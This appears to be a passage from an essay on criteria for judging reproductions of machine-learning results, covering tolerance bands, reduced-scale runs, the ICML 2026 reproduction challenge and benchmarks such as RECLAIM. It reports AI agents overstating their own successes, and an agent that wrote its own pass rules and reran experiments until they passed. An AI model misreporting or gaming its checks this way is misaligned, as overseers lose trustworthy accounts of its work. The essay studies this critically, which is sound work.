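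The success rate falls from 50% to 5% even though no result changes. Seven of the eleven papers in the first row had no experiment with an identical outcome, so a rule requiring identical outcomes would have counted them as complete failures. The 75% rule is also harsh, because it penalizes papers for experiments the researchers didn't have time to finish.

The 50% from this study is still hard to compare with Raff's 63.5%, because the criterion is only one of several differences between the two studies. Gundersen and colleagues note that Raff chose papers relevant to a software library he had written, so he had unusual experience with the methods, and that he doesn't explain how he evaluated a claim. They had less experience with the methods they tested and worked under a fixed time limit.

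### Scoring the share of the gain

A reproducer can also measure how much of the claimed improvement they recover, a standard between matching the exact number and matching only the order of the results. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents this way. It uses the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 between June 2024 and May 2025, in 21 successive records.

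Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks starts from the program behind one record. The agent can get hints about the next improvement, such as a description in pseudocode or a short imitation paper, and has to write a program that trains as fast as the next record. Its score on the task is the fraction of speedup recovered:

(old record time − agent's time)/(old record time − new record time).

In an invented example, the old record took 10 minutes, the new one took 8 and the agent's program takes 9. The program scores 0.5 because it recovers half of the speedup. A program that takes 11 minutes scores −0.5, and one that takes 7 scores 1.5. Zhao and colleagues reran the human records on the hardware that the agents used, so that differences in hardware wouldn't affect the scores. They also left out one record whose whole speedup came from a new version of PyTorch. The agents they tested, which used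 language models from early 2025, struggled to recover the speedups even with detailed hints.

A similar score works for accuracy. Suppose a paper reports 75.0% for the baseline and 79.4% for its method, a gain of 4.4 points, and the reproduction also gets 75.0% for the baseline. The table compares three rules across different reproduced results for the method.

| New result for the method | Share of the gain recovered | Within 5% of 79.4%? | Beats the baseline? |
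|---|---|---|---|
| 74.8% | −5% | No | No |
| 75.5% | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| 77.2% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| 79.4% | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 84.0% | 205% | No | Yes |

A result of 77.2% passes both of the other rules despite losing half of the paper's improvement, and so does 75.5%, which keeps almost none of it. RECLAIM graded the LayerNorm Scaling run as reproduced even though it recovered only 14% of the claimed improvement.

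The share of the original gain recovered depends on the new baseline as much as on the method's new result. With a baseline of 77.2% in the second setup, the method would have recovered none of the original 4.4 points, while with a baseline of 72.8% it would have recovered all of them. Someone who runs only the method can't tell these cases apart.

Someone who needs a verdict still has to choose the minimum share of SharpZO's lead over ZIP that a rerun must recover. The two weakened versions of SharpZO recover 74% and 68%, so a minimum of 75% would exclude both, along with the invented rerun at 77.9% accuracy, which recovers 71%. If correct runs of SharpZO average 79.42% accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point, that minimum would also exclude about one in ten of them, even with ZIP's accuracy held fixed.

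The score becomes unreliable when the claimed gain is small. If each method has a standard deviation of 1 point and the claimed gain is 4.4 points, the share of the gain recovered by single runs has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Five runs of each method reduce that to 14. If the claimed gain is only 1 point, the standard deviation for single runs is 141 percentage points, and the score is nearly uninformative. In an average over many tasks, a few tasks with small gains can outweigh all the others. Zhao and colleagues also report an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the scores before averaging.

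Selective reporting also lowers the share of the gain that a reproduction recovers. If the 79.4% was the best of five runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 1.16 points of the gain were probably luck, and a faithful reproduction would recover about 74% of the gain on average. Requiring at least 75% would then reject most faithful reproductions that rely on a single run.

A high share also doesn't prove that the agent reproduced the paper's method. In the speedrunning benchmark, an agent that ignores the hint and saves the same time in a different way gets full marks. Zhao and colleagues also measure how similar the agent's code is to the human record's, but they report this separately from the speedup score.

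## What can a smaller run say about a full-size result?

The rules described so far compare two experiments of about the same size, but many reproducers can't afford to match the size of the original. In July 2026 SAI, an organization that computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded, checked all 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's ICML. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, puts the median cost of fully reproducing a paper at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 papers at more than $100,000 each.

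A reproducer who can't afford the full experiment can run a smaller one. If only full-size runs count, many results will often go unchecked, as when Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues dropped eight of the 30 papers in their study because they couldn't get the data or hardware. But a smaller run often measures something the paper never reported, so there is no published number to set a tolerance around.

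### Five ways to shrink an experiment

| What the reproducer cuts | What can go wrong | What more small runs would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The score differs from the full-test score by chance | The whole problem, if each run uses new items |
| Seeds | The average is unlucky, and nobody knows the spread | The whole problem |
| Some of the paper's experiments | An untested claim is false | Nothing |
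| Training data or steps | The model falls short of its final quality, and methods may rank differently | Only the noise |
| Model size | The effect grows, shrinks or disappears | Only the noise |

Cutting test items or seeds makes a result noisier. Cutting the model, the data or the training changes the quantity that the run measures. Suppose that the small experiment averages μ_small, the full one averages μ_full, and single small runs have a standard deviation of σ. If a reproducer uses the average of n small runs as an estimate of the full result, the expected squared error is

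(μ_small − μ_full)² + σ²/n.

More runs shrink only the second term. For example, a method might average 79.4% after full training and 76.4% after half of it, with a σ of 1 point. The typical error, which is the square root of the formula's value, is 3.2 points for one short run and 3.0 points for the average of ten. A 95% prediction interval from ten short runs would typically extend from 74.0% to 78.8%, which excludes the correct full-size average of 79.4%.

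A reproducer can also make a reproduction smaller by running only some of the paper's experiments. Even if these are full-size and match perfectly, the match covers only those experiments. If the reproducer chose them because they needed little compute or had the clearest code, the others are probably harder to reproduce.

Two runs that use half the usual number of training steps can give quite different results if one was planned at that length and the other was a full-length run stopped halfway. Most training programs take large steps at first and gradually reduce them, and the model often improves quickly near the end, when the steps become small. The run stopped halfway misses this phase, which the planned run reaches because its step size falls twice as fast.

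Comparing methods before training ends can change which one wins. An optimizer is the procedure that sets how the weights change at each step, and AdamW is the usual choice for language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared newer optimizers with AdamW and found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during training as the step size falls. A comparison at the halfway point could therefore give the opposite order from one at the end.

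### Ten test questions or five hundred

Cutting test items is the easiest reduction to analyse, because the formula for the variation from a data split, √(p(1 − p)/n), also applies here, with p as the accuracy and n as the number of questions. The 95% margin is about 1.96 times that standard deviation. For a score of 70%, the margin is ±28 points with 10 questions and ±4 points with 500. The approximation is rough with only 10 questions. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 40% to 89%, so seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with both a poor model and an excellent one.

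The table shows how the number of questions affects two rules. The third column is for a model whose true accuracy equals the reported 70%, with a 5% band. The last column compares a method that solves 75% of questions with one that solves 70%, under the assumption that the two sets of answers are independent.

| Test questions | 95% margin (points) | Faithful runs outside a 5% band | Better method scores higher |
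|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 73% | 50% |
| 50 | 13 | 64% | 67% |
| 100 | 9 | 45% | 76% |
| 500 | 4 | 9% | 96% |

With ten questions, the better method wins 50% of the time, ties 19% and loses 31%. A comparison that small provides little evidence for or against a five-point improvement.

These margins apply only when the questions are a fresh sample. A random half of the original 500 has a margin of 4 points relative to the score on the whole set. The half must be random because the first 250 questions in a file may share a topic or be easier than the rest.

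### The rules of the ICML 2026 challenge

The largest collection of reduced-scale runs so far probably comes from the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and alphaXiv, which builds software for reproducing papers, ran the challenge from July 15 to August 2. Participants chose an accepted paper, gave it to a coding agent, and published a logbook of the agent's experiments and results, claim by claim (Hugging Face, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026).

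Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs agents to do a small local run first, to find bugs. They must then run at least one "scaled" experiment on Hugging Face's computers for each empirical claim where a substantive experiment is feasible. They may use a toy setup only if the real one is unavailable or infeasible, and they must then label the result as toy, explain the obstacle and not present the result as a full reproduction. The summary page compares the reproduction's scope, hardware, time and cost with those of a full replication.

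A scaled run can be smaller than the paper's. The agent only has to record the run's size relative to the original, so the judge has to decide how small a run can be before it counts as a toy.

Under the scoring rules in a page of answers from Hugging Face (2026), a participant gets 2 points per claim for a full reproduction or a full falsification, 1 point for a toy-scale reproduction and nothing otherwise. On this wording, a small run earns a point only if it agrees with the paper. Not treating a failed small run as a refutation is sensible, but the rule also gives participants a reason to keep adjusting a small experiment until it agrees.

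The label "toy" covers reduced scale or scope, such as a subset of the data, a substitute task or a model far weaker than the original. It doesn't cover every change of model. If a paper used a commercial model through a paid service, and that model wasn't the paper's own contribution, participants could still earn full credit with an open model of a similar class, as long as they documented the substitution and explained why the two were comparable.

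Allowing a substitute model makes many papers affordable to check, but it changes what the check can show. Suppose a paper reports that a new prompt raises a commercial model's accuracy from 60% to 68%. Those figures don't apply to the substitute, so the reproducer can check only whether the prompt still helps. If it does, the finding holds more generally than the paper showed, but if it doesn't, the paper may still be right about the commercial model.

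The organizers also promised $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who applied, and all 750 places were gone by July 17 (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for an H100, $20 buys ten hours. The credits totaled $15,000, less than the cost of two papers at SAI's median. Participants could also spend their own money, but most of the challenge could only have tested claims that are cheap to test.

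### What the challenge found

In 19 days, 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, according to a third-party summary of Abid's Hugging Face post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of all 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | About 1,135 | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | About 510 | 23% |
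| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

The summary also gives a total of 35,908 extracted claims. That would be 16 per paper, far more than the roughly 5.4 per paper for the two leading participants on the leaderboard. The total works out to 5.3 claims per logbook, so it probably counts each claim once for every logbook that tests it.

The 51% is a lenient measure. If every claim were false and a judge wrongly verified one in eight, 49% of papers with five claims each would still have at least one verified claim. The 12% is stricter, but it isn't the share of papers that would reproduce with enough effort, because missing materials and limited-scale tests left many claims inconclusive. SAI, which ran the code for the ICML talks, completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them (8%). The two projects chose papers and measured success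 differently, so the 8% and 12% are not directly comparable.

Toy results made up very little of the winning scores. A commenter on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant, rebuilt the leaderboard from its public files. The recount is unofficial, but its totals follow from the scoring rule.

| Participant | Logbooks | Verified | Falsified | Toy | Inconclusive | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
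| ai-sherpa | 363 | 1,770 | 160 | 3 | 8 | 3,863 |
| ProCreations | 352 | 1,614 | 267 | 43 | 18 | 3,805 |

Only 46 of these 3,883 verdicts were "toy". The leader published about 19 logbooks a day and still got full credit for almost every claim. Many claims need no large experiment because they concern a theorem or numbers already in the paper, which could explain this pattern. But a generous judge would produce the same pattern, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

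In *Falsification logbook*, ProCreations rejected all six claims taken from a paper on reasoning in language models by doing arithmetic on the paper's own tables, which took a few seconds and didn't require running a model. For example, a claimed drop of 45% came out at 35.19%. The six rejections earned 12 points if the judge accepted them all, while six reduced-scale training runs would have earned 6.

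Other participants ran experiments that were too far from the claim to test it. One paper proposes a way to process long texts in segments and claims that this cuts peak memory use about sixfold. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave ten mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, an unrelated model that runs on Anthropic's computers, and it solved three. The participant, not the judge, labeled this toy-scale support for the memory claim in the logbook. Even ten thousand problems wouldn't have tested that claim, because the experiment didn't measure memory or use the paper's method.

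The judge was a language model, GLM-5.2 according to the recount. Salunkhe and colleagues write that the organizers told it to treat each logbook's own assessment as untrusted. It could still judge only the evidence it was given, and the recount found 405 claims that it had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another.

One of these was a mathematical result that covers values of a quantity α up to and including 2/3. The first participant tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the result fails there. The second tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at only three widths and found agreement. That participant had also seen a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks. Both calculations may well have been right, but the second covered fewer of the cases in the claim and missed those where the first found a failure.

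Salunkhe and colleagues also report that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification and found that some were wrong. Others held up, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a loss function that differed between a paper's theory and its code. Authors confirmed the problems in several papers and began corrections. The pages about the challenge describe a review of the winners' logbooks but no comparable recheck of every "verified" verdict, so false passes are more likely to survive than false fails.

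### Choosing an experiment that is already small

RECLAIM avoids the problem of having no published number to compare against by looking for a small experiment inside the paper. Researchers usually emphasize results from their largest model or their full set of tests, but they often report smaller versions too. Each target is the reported configuration that needs the least compute while still supporting the central claim, so the 5% band applies to two results at the same scale.

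The smaller run of SharpZO covers one of the eleven datasets and one of the image encoders that the paper tests, so a match leaves the other results untested.

The benchmark also leaves out experiments that need more than 96 hours on an H100. Its builders grouped papers by how much compute they needed and, within each group, audited those that needed the least first. They had to estimate most of the compute figures themselves, because only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough information to determine them directly.

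Over all 400 attempts, agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours available, or 18.5%. The figure is so low partly because they used only 6.2% of their hours in the band with the largest allocations, which covered 12 papers and 48 attempts. They reproduced one result in that band. In the other bands, they reproduced 72 results in 352 attempts, or 20%.

Salunkhe and colleagues conclude that compute doesn't limit reproduction. That seems right for these four agents, since more compute can't help an agent that stops early. But an agent that got every other step right would still need compute to train the model, and the compute-heavy papers more often require full training. The low success rate on those papers also suggests that RECLAIM's overall rate of 18% would be lower if its targets were the headline experiments.

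A tight budget or time limit can itself cause failures. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, a benchmark that allows four hours per task and attributes 24.4% of failed runs to insufficient budget or time. An agent's failure under such a limit may be due as much to the limit as to the agent's ability.

Other benchmarks fall between these two. *PaperBench* (Starace et al.) gave each agent one A10, a modest data-centre GPU, for up to 12 hours. Extending the limit to 36 hours for an agent based on OpenAI's o1 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. *ResearchGym* (2026), which asks agents to improve on existing methods, allows one GPU for up to 24 hours. An agent based on GPT-5 stopped making progress after about nine hours. Both agents used models that are no longer the strongest, and a better agent might make more use of the extra time.

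*SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its tasks from research code but keeps costs down by asking for tiny versions of the experiments, such as training on a handful of examples or for a single pass through the data. Experts ran the same tiny versions beforehand, so the agent has a number to match even though the original paper never reported one. A match shows that the agent can install and run the code. It is almost no evidence about whether the paper's result is correct, because nobody has run the experiment at a size where that result should appear.

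### Gains that shrink as models grow

A small run can reproduce a small result perfectly and still mislead readers about the large one. Earlier papers had reported that newer optimizers trained 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When Wen and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of every optimizer separately, including AdamW's, most of that advantage disappeared. The best of the new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on language models with 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

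A speed-up of 1.4 saves 29% of the training steps, while one of 1.1 saves 9%. A reproducer could reasonably run only the smallest model and measure 1.4, but would be mistaken to tell someone with a larger model to expect the same saving.

The part of the advantage that came from a poorly tuned baseline is a separate problem, which can arise at any size. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE*, a post about training coding agents, describes the same problem in its own field, where researchers often compare new methods with baselines that nobody has fully tuned. A small experiment takes little enough compute that a reproducer can tune both the new method and the baseline.

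Running several sizes and extending the trend is better than running one, but the prediction depends on which curve is chosen. Suppose a reproducer has only the two speed-ups from Wen and colleagues, 1.4 and 1.1, and wants to predict the speed-up for a model 12 times larger again, with 14.4 billion weights. Two curves that fit both points exactly give different predictions. If each twelvefold increase in size subtracts 0.3, the speed-up falls to 0.8 and the new optimizer is slower than AdamW. If each increase divides the advantage by four, from 0.4 to 0.1 and then to 0.025, the speed-up is 1.025 and the new optimizer is still slightly faster.

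### Effects that appear only at larger scale

The opposite can happen too. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples with the reasoning written out. These are the results for three sizes of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

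| Weights in the model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with worked reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

A reproducer who could run only the smallest model would have found a slight loss, well within chance, and might have concluded that the method doesn't work, even though the run was faithful in every respect except size. The minimum size also depends on how a model is trained. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B has only 1.5 billion weights, but it writes out its reasoning and gets useful results because its developers trained it on answers that include written reasoning. A reproducer therefore can't assume that a minimum size from an old paper still applies.

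The length of a run matters in the same way as its size. Snowflake's post describes training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. In one version, the reward rose steadily to 74.5% and began to collapse only in the 42nd pass through the tasks, so anyone who had stopped after 40 passes would have reported stable training. The ICML challenge included similar cases, in which short experiments supported a claim and longer ones produced counterexamples.

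### What a small success and a small failure justify

How far a result from a small run should change someone's mind depends on how often it would occur if the claim were false at full size. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of holding at full size. If it holds, a small run confirms it 80% of the time. If it doesn't, the small run still appears to confirm it 40% of the time, because some effects exist only in small models. A small success then raises the probability from 50% to 67%, and a small failure lowers it to 25%. The run would be nearly worthless if the effect needed a large model and the small run therefore confirmed a true claim only 45% of the time, since a success would raise the probability only to 53% and a failure would lower it only to 48%.

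A reproducer can often judge in advance which case applies by asking whether shrinking the run makes success easier or harder. Snowflake made it easier by picking 160 tasks that a small model could already solve at least once in four attempts, then training the model on only those for up to hundreds of passes. A sound training program should teach the model nearly all of them. Two public programs, after some adaptation, reached a reward of about 70% and couldn't sustain it, which is good evidence that they would also have trouble with 20,000 tasks. Success on the 160 would have been much weaker evidence about the full set, because a few familiar tasks are easier to learn.

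A result is usually harder to reproduce with a small model than with a large one. A failure may therefore mean only that the small model lacks an ability the method relies on. A success is more persuasive because it came under worse conditions, but it is evidence that the effect exists, not of how large it is, as the shrinking speed-ups show.

AI agents can also misread failures in small tests. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to work on questions from unpublished papers. They proposed directions that expert reviewers found impressive, then quickly abandoned them after tests on low-quality or synthetic data. Both finished with more than half of their model-call budget unspent, so they could have afforded better tests.

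Small tests are more useful for finding mistakes than for confirming results, though they don't guarantee either. In RECLAIM, 62% of successful runs included a small trial to check that the code worked, but so did 49% of failed runs. A more telling sign was that successful agents, when they had to rebuild a method, checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before using much compute on it.

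Scale matters least when a claim is meant to hold without exception. If a theorem covers every α up to 2/3, one valid counterexample at α = 2/3 refutes it, however little compute it took to find. Successful tests at smaller values can't prove the theorem, no matter how many there are. If a claim is about an average, such as a method's accuracy on EuroSAT, one bad result from a smaller model doesn't refute the claim, and the reproducer should report it as a result for that model.

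## Who should set the rule, and may it change once the result is known?

The invented SharpZO rerun at 77.9% passes with a two-point band and fails with a one-point band. Choosing between them before the run is a judgement about the experiment, but anyone who chooses after seeing the 77.9% is deciding whether the rerun passes.

### When the result comes before the rule

This can go wrong even when researchers are honest. They can analyse the same data in many reasonable ways, which psychologists call "researcher degrees of freedom". According to *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024), this flexibility leads to more false positives and inflated effects when combined with selective reporting. Teams that asked the same question of the same dataset have reached contradictory answers because of seemingly trivial choices.

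Suppose a paper reports results on five datasets, and a flawed reproduction has a 20% chance of falling within the band on each. If the reproducer names one dataset in advance, the flawed reproduction passes 20% of the time. If they choose the dataset after seeing the results, it passes 67% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Running a single dataset five times and keeping the best result has the same effect.

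The bias can also favour failure. The ICML challenge gave a falsification twice as many points as a toy-scale success, so a participant could gain from a rule that was too strict.

The usual remedy is preregistration, which began with clinical trials. In the procedure described by *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers publish their hypotheses, design and planned analysis with a time stamp before the experiments start, then follow the plan as closely as possible and report any departures. Preregistration suits reproductions well because the original paper has already stated the claim. If that paper omits a setting, the reproducer can't register its value, but *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the range to search or the method of choosing instead.

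*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) reports interviews with researchers about preregistration. Four valued it as a check on choosing metrics and outcomes after seeing results. They also saw limits, since a researcher may already know the test data from earlier work. One enthusiast doubted that the protocol would have suited an analysis they had done earlier, which had led to important insights. That objection applies more to exploratory research than to reproductions.

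Many replications don't state a rule. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) examined ten replication studies and found that only six clearly stated the basis for their verdict. One declared success without giving any basis, and none used a prediction interval.

### Who knows enough, and who gains?

| Who sets the rule | What they know | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
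| The paper's authors | How much their results vary and which details matter | A generous rule protects their paper |
| The benchmark's builders | How a rule works across many papers, but less about each one | They want a test that is neither trivial nor impossible |
| A grader at marking time | What the run did and what result it got | Often nothing, but the result may influence the rule |
| The agent | The paper, its own code and possibly its own results | It passes or fails by the rule |

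Authors can supply unpublished information, such as how much their results varied between random seeds. PaperBench's builders got this kind of help with their 20 rubrics, but it is hard to get for a larger collection. Salunkhe and colleagues say they didn't have people reproduce RECLAIM's 100 papers partly because it would be difficult to confirm the intended practice with every paper's authors.

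Builders can set one rule for everyone before any agent starts, as RECLAIM's did. They used a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, to read the papers and propose the targets, and later tested it as one of the four agents. One of the builders reviewed every target, and MiniMax-M2.7 finished last, so there is no sign that it benefited. A model that isn't competing would still be safer.

A builder's rule can also leave nothing to the grader's judgement. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which tests agents on social science papers, grades each number by how far it is from the original. A number within 2% gets an A, within 20% a B, within 40% a C and within 60% a D. Anything further away, or with the wrong sign, gets an E, and a missing number gets an F. The SharpZO rerun would get an A. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's run on the LayerNorm Scaling paper would get a B for its perplexity and an E for the improvement,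 so someone still has to decide which number to grade.

A grader who sets part of the rule while marking can respond to things nobody foresaw. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), a judge decides whether the agent used a valid method for each target. If the method is invalid or unclear, a matching number gets no credit. This catches lucky matches that a tolerance band would accept. But the judge works from the agent's report without inspecting the complete code, so a correct analysis with a poor explanation can fail. A matching number may also make a doubtful method look sound, which is a good reason to judge the method before revealing the number.

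The system in *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) gives the criteria only to a separate judge, not to the agents that do the work. An agent that has read the paper being reproduced may still have the target value, but it isn't told how close its result must be.

Agents' assessments of their own work are unreliable even when someone else sets the target. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions and the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the grader confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when the grader confirmed 27.

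### An agent that wrote its own rules

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had a coding agent choose which claims to reproduce and write an acceptance rule for each. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4, then had to rebuild the method, run the experiments and judge the results. It received each paper's source text and any available data, but wasn't allowed to use the original authors' code.

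The agent worked on four papers, three times each, with no shared files between runs. All four apply machine learning to physical systems:

- PIFT estimates physical quantities from measurements and known laws, along with the uncertainty of the estimates.
- PINN-I trains neural networks to solve equations.
- PINN-II uses similar networks to find unknown coefficients in equations.
- SINDy searches for a short equation that describes how a system changes over time.

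A single percentage band wouldn't suit all the claims in these papers, so the agent sorted its targets into four kinds.

| Kind of target | Example | What the agent has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | An error or a coefficient | How to measure the difference, its units and the largest difference allowed |
| Distributional | The spread of an uncertain estimate | Which properties to compare, such as the mean or the number of peaks, and any threshold |
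| Structural | The terms that appear in an equation | Which relationships must hold, and which of them did |
| Visual | A figure whose appearance is part of the claim | The original figure, the new one and a comparison of the two |

One PIFT result is a distribution with two peaks, so a reproduction must also have two peaks, but it doesn't need identical random samples. One SINDy example describes the flow behind a cylinder, and the paper doesn't include the simulation data needed to check every digit of the coefficients, so the agent's evidence covers the form of the equation and the shape of the flow's path over time. Someone who hadn't studied the paper closely might have set a numeric rule for this example, which would have been unfair.

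The agent had to record each rule before judging its output. If the paper gave a tolerance, the agent used it, and otherwise it had to explain the one it chose. Separate software then checked the evidence and rejected copied figures, results without a recorded run, and numeric claims supported only by a picture. It also stored digital fingerprints of the code, settings and outputs to expose later changes. Hans and Bilionis describe no such protection for the rules, and no check on whether a tolerance was reasonable.

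The agent marked all 158 targets as matched, but this is weaker evidence of success than it seems because the software didn't mark a run as complete until every target had a match. If the agent stopped early, it received a standard prompt to continue until it had matched them all. It could document a failure instead, but the run would then stay incomplete. The agent therefore had a reason to write rules that it could pass, though this may not have influenced it.

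The runs also differed in ways that the perfect score hides.

| Paper | Targets in each of the three runs | Claims with the same kind of rule in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| PIFT | 8, 8, 25 | 8 of 11 |
| PINN-I | 8, 8, 8 | 4 of 8 |
| PINN-II | 9, 9, 15 | 5 of 11 |
| SINDy | 20, 20, 20 | 19 of 20 |

One PIFT run had 25 targets because the agent counted the panels of a figure separately. One PINN-II run had 15 because the agent included claims from the appendix. The number of targets would affect the score if any target failed, since one failure would lower the score by 12.5 percentage points in a run with eight targets but by only 4 points in a run with 25. In the two PINN papers, the agent sometimes treated the same claim as numeric in one run, requiring a particular accuracy, and as structural in another, requiring only the right pattern.

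Accuracy varied even more. For one coefficient in Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the three errors were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three results counted as matches, though the largest error was about 500 times the smallest.

Writing a rule in advance also doesn't limit the number of attempts. Across the twelve runs, the agent replaced 25 recorded program executions with corrected ones before it accepted its final evidence. Correcting mistakes is a normal part of rebuilding a method, and the software kept the discarded attempts. But readers need to know about them, because an agent that keeps making changes until it passes may stop at a lucky result.

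### The same results under fixed thresholds

Hans and Bilionis then applied their own thresholds to 13 numeric claims in each of the three runs, which gave 39 results. They based the thresholds on the accuracy reported in each paper, fixed them before comparing the runs, and ignored the agent's tolerances.

| Paper | Largest error allowed | Results within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PINN-I | 1% | 11 of 12 |
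| PINN-II | 10% | 23 of 24 |
| SINDy | 0.1% | 3 of 3 |

PIFT has no suitable numeric claim. The two results outside the thresholds are a solution of the Schrödinger equation, with an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1%, and a coefficient in the Navier–Stokes equations, with an error of 16.4% against a limit of 10%. The agent had marked both as matched, so its own rules for them must have been looser or of a different kind.

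Of the 39 results, 37 fell within the thresholds, so the agent probably didn't pass much bad numerical work. But its rules caught neither of the two misses. Hans and Bilionis also fitted a statistical model to estimate how often another result would fall within the threshold, and got 79% for PINN-I, 90% for PINN-II and 73% for SINDy. These estimates are rough, especially for SINDy, which has only one numeric claim, but they are well below the agent's 100%.

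The researchers' thresholds involve judgement too. The PINN-II paper reports coefficient errors below 5% on clean data and tests the method on data with up to 10% noise. Hans and Bilionis took their 10% limit from the noise level, while acknowledging that noise and coefficient error are different things. A 5% limit would also have excluded the 7.3% error for Burgers' equation, leaving at most 36 results within the limit.

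Most of the 158 matches concern patterns, distributions or figures, which these thresholds can't test, and nobody judged that evidence a second time. Hans and Bilionis also didn't run the agent without their system, so we can't tell whether writing the rules first made the agent more careful. The study does show that an agent can propose sensible kinds of rule for very different claims. Someone other than the agent should approve and lock the targets and tolerances before the first experiment.

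### When the rule itself is wrong

A rule fixed in advance can still be a bad one. CORE-Bench's original grader rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences, and keeping that rule for consistency would have kept the scores wrong. But when benchmark builders revise a rule, they may notice only the faults that hurt a system they care about. Each change also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

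RECLAIM keeps its rules fixed during grading. If the target is faulty and an agent reproduces the correct related quantity, the run scores 6 and counts as partial. Salunkhe and colleagues also left a known inconsistency in the rubric. A printed number with no record of the run behind it can score 0 or 1, depending on which part of the rubric the grader applies. Neither score counts as a success, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the reproduction rate. They designed the benchmark for others to rebuild each year from new papers, so small corrections like this can wait for the next edition.

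A fault in the rule that changes many verdicts should be fixed without delay, even after the results are known, but the reason for the change should hold no matter who benefits. For example, it is reasonable to change the rule because the grader rejects a correct answer over its last decimal place, but not because someone believes the model is too capable to have failed.

The builders should then apply the correction to every system, so they need to save the outputs for regrading. They should publish the old and new scores for the same runs. If they also change the tasks or rerun the agents, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the corrected rule.

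The builders also have to recheck passes, not only failures. Suppose an agent correctly reproduces 60 of 100 results, and the grader misjudges 10% of the correct results and 10% of the incorrect ones. It rejects six correct results and accepts four incorrect ones, so the agent scores 58. If the builders recheck only the failures, they restore the six and the score rises to 64, which is further from the true 60 than the original score was. If they recheck the passes too, they also remove the four incorrect results and the score is 60.

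Passes tend to get less attention than failures, as they did in the ICML challenge. When Nadgir and colleagues revised CORE-Bench, they used language models to look for problems in both passed and failed tasks. They then inspected every failure by hand, but only the passes the models had flagged. For a companion set of tasks from other fields, they later checked only the failures, and as a result removed five of 24 tasks and regraded one. The removals may well have been right, but checking only failures can't find tasks that agents pass for the wrong reason.

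*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the easy and medium versions of CORE-Bench frequently left the answer in plotting code or results files.

### A specification for one result

SharpZO's accuracy on EuroSAT is a good result to specify because it is cheap to reproduce. The estimate in RECLAIM's entry for the paper is 0.07 H100-hours per run, so ten runs would cost about $1.40 at $2 per H100-hour. The reproducer would publish the following time-stamped specification before the first run.

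| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Target | The 79.42% accuracy reported for SharpZO on EuroSAT, with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and 16 training images per class |
| Method | The authors' released code and settings, with a public record of every change |
| Metric | Percentage of test images labelled correctly, averaged over all runs without rounding |
| Scale | The paper's full training length and complete test set |
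| Training images | The paper's own selection if the code identifies it; otherwise a new selection for each seed |
| Seeds | 1 to 10, with every result reported; a run that crashes starts again with the same seed |
| Band | An average from 78.42% to 80.42%, including both limits |
| Edge of the band | If the average is within two standard errors of either limit, inside or outside, run seeds 11 to 20; the average of all twenty then decides |
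| Inside the band | Reproduced |
| Outside the band | Inconclusive if 79.42% lies within the 95% prediction interval from all the runs; otherwise not reproduced |

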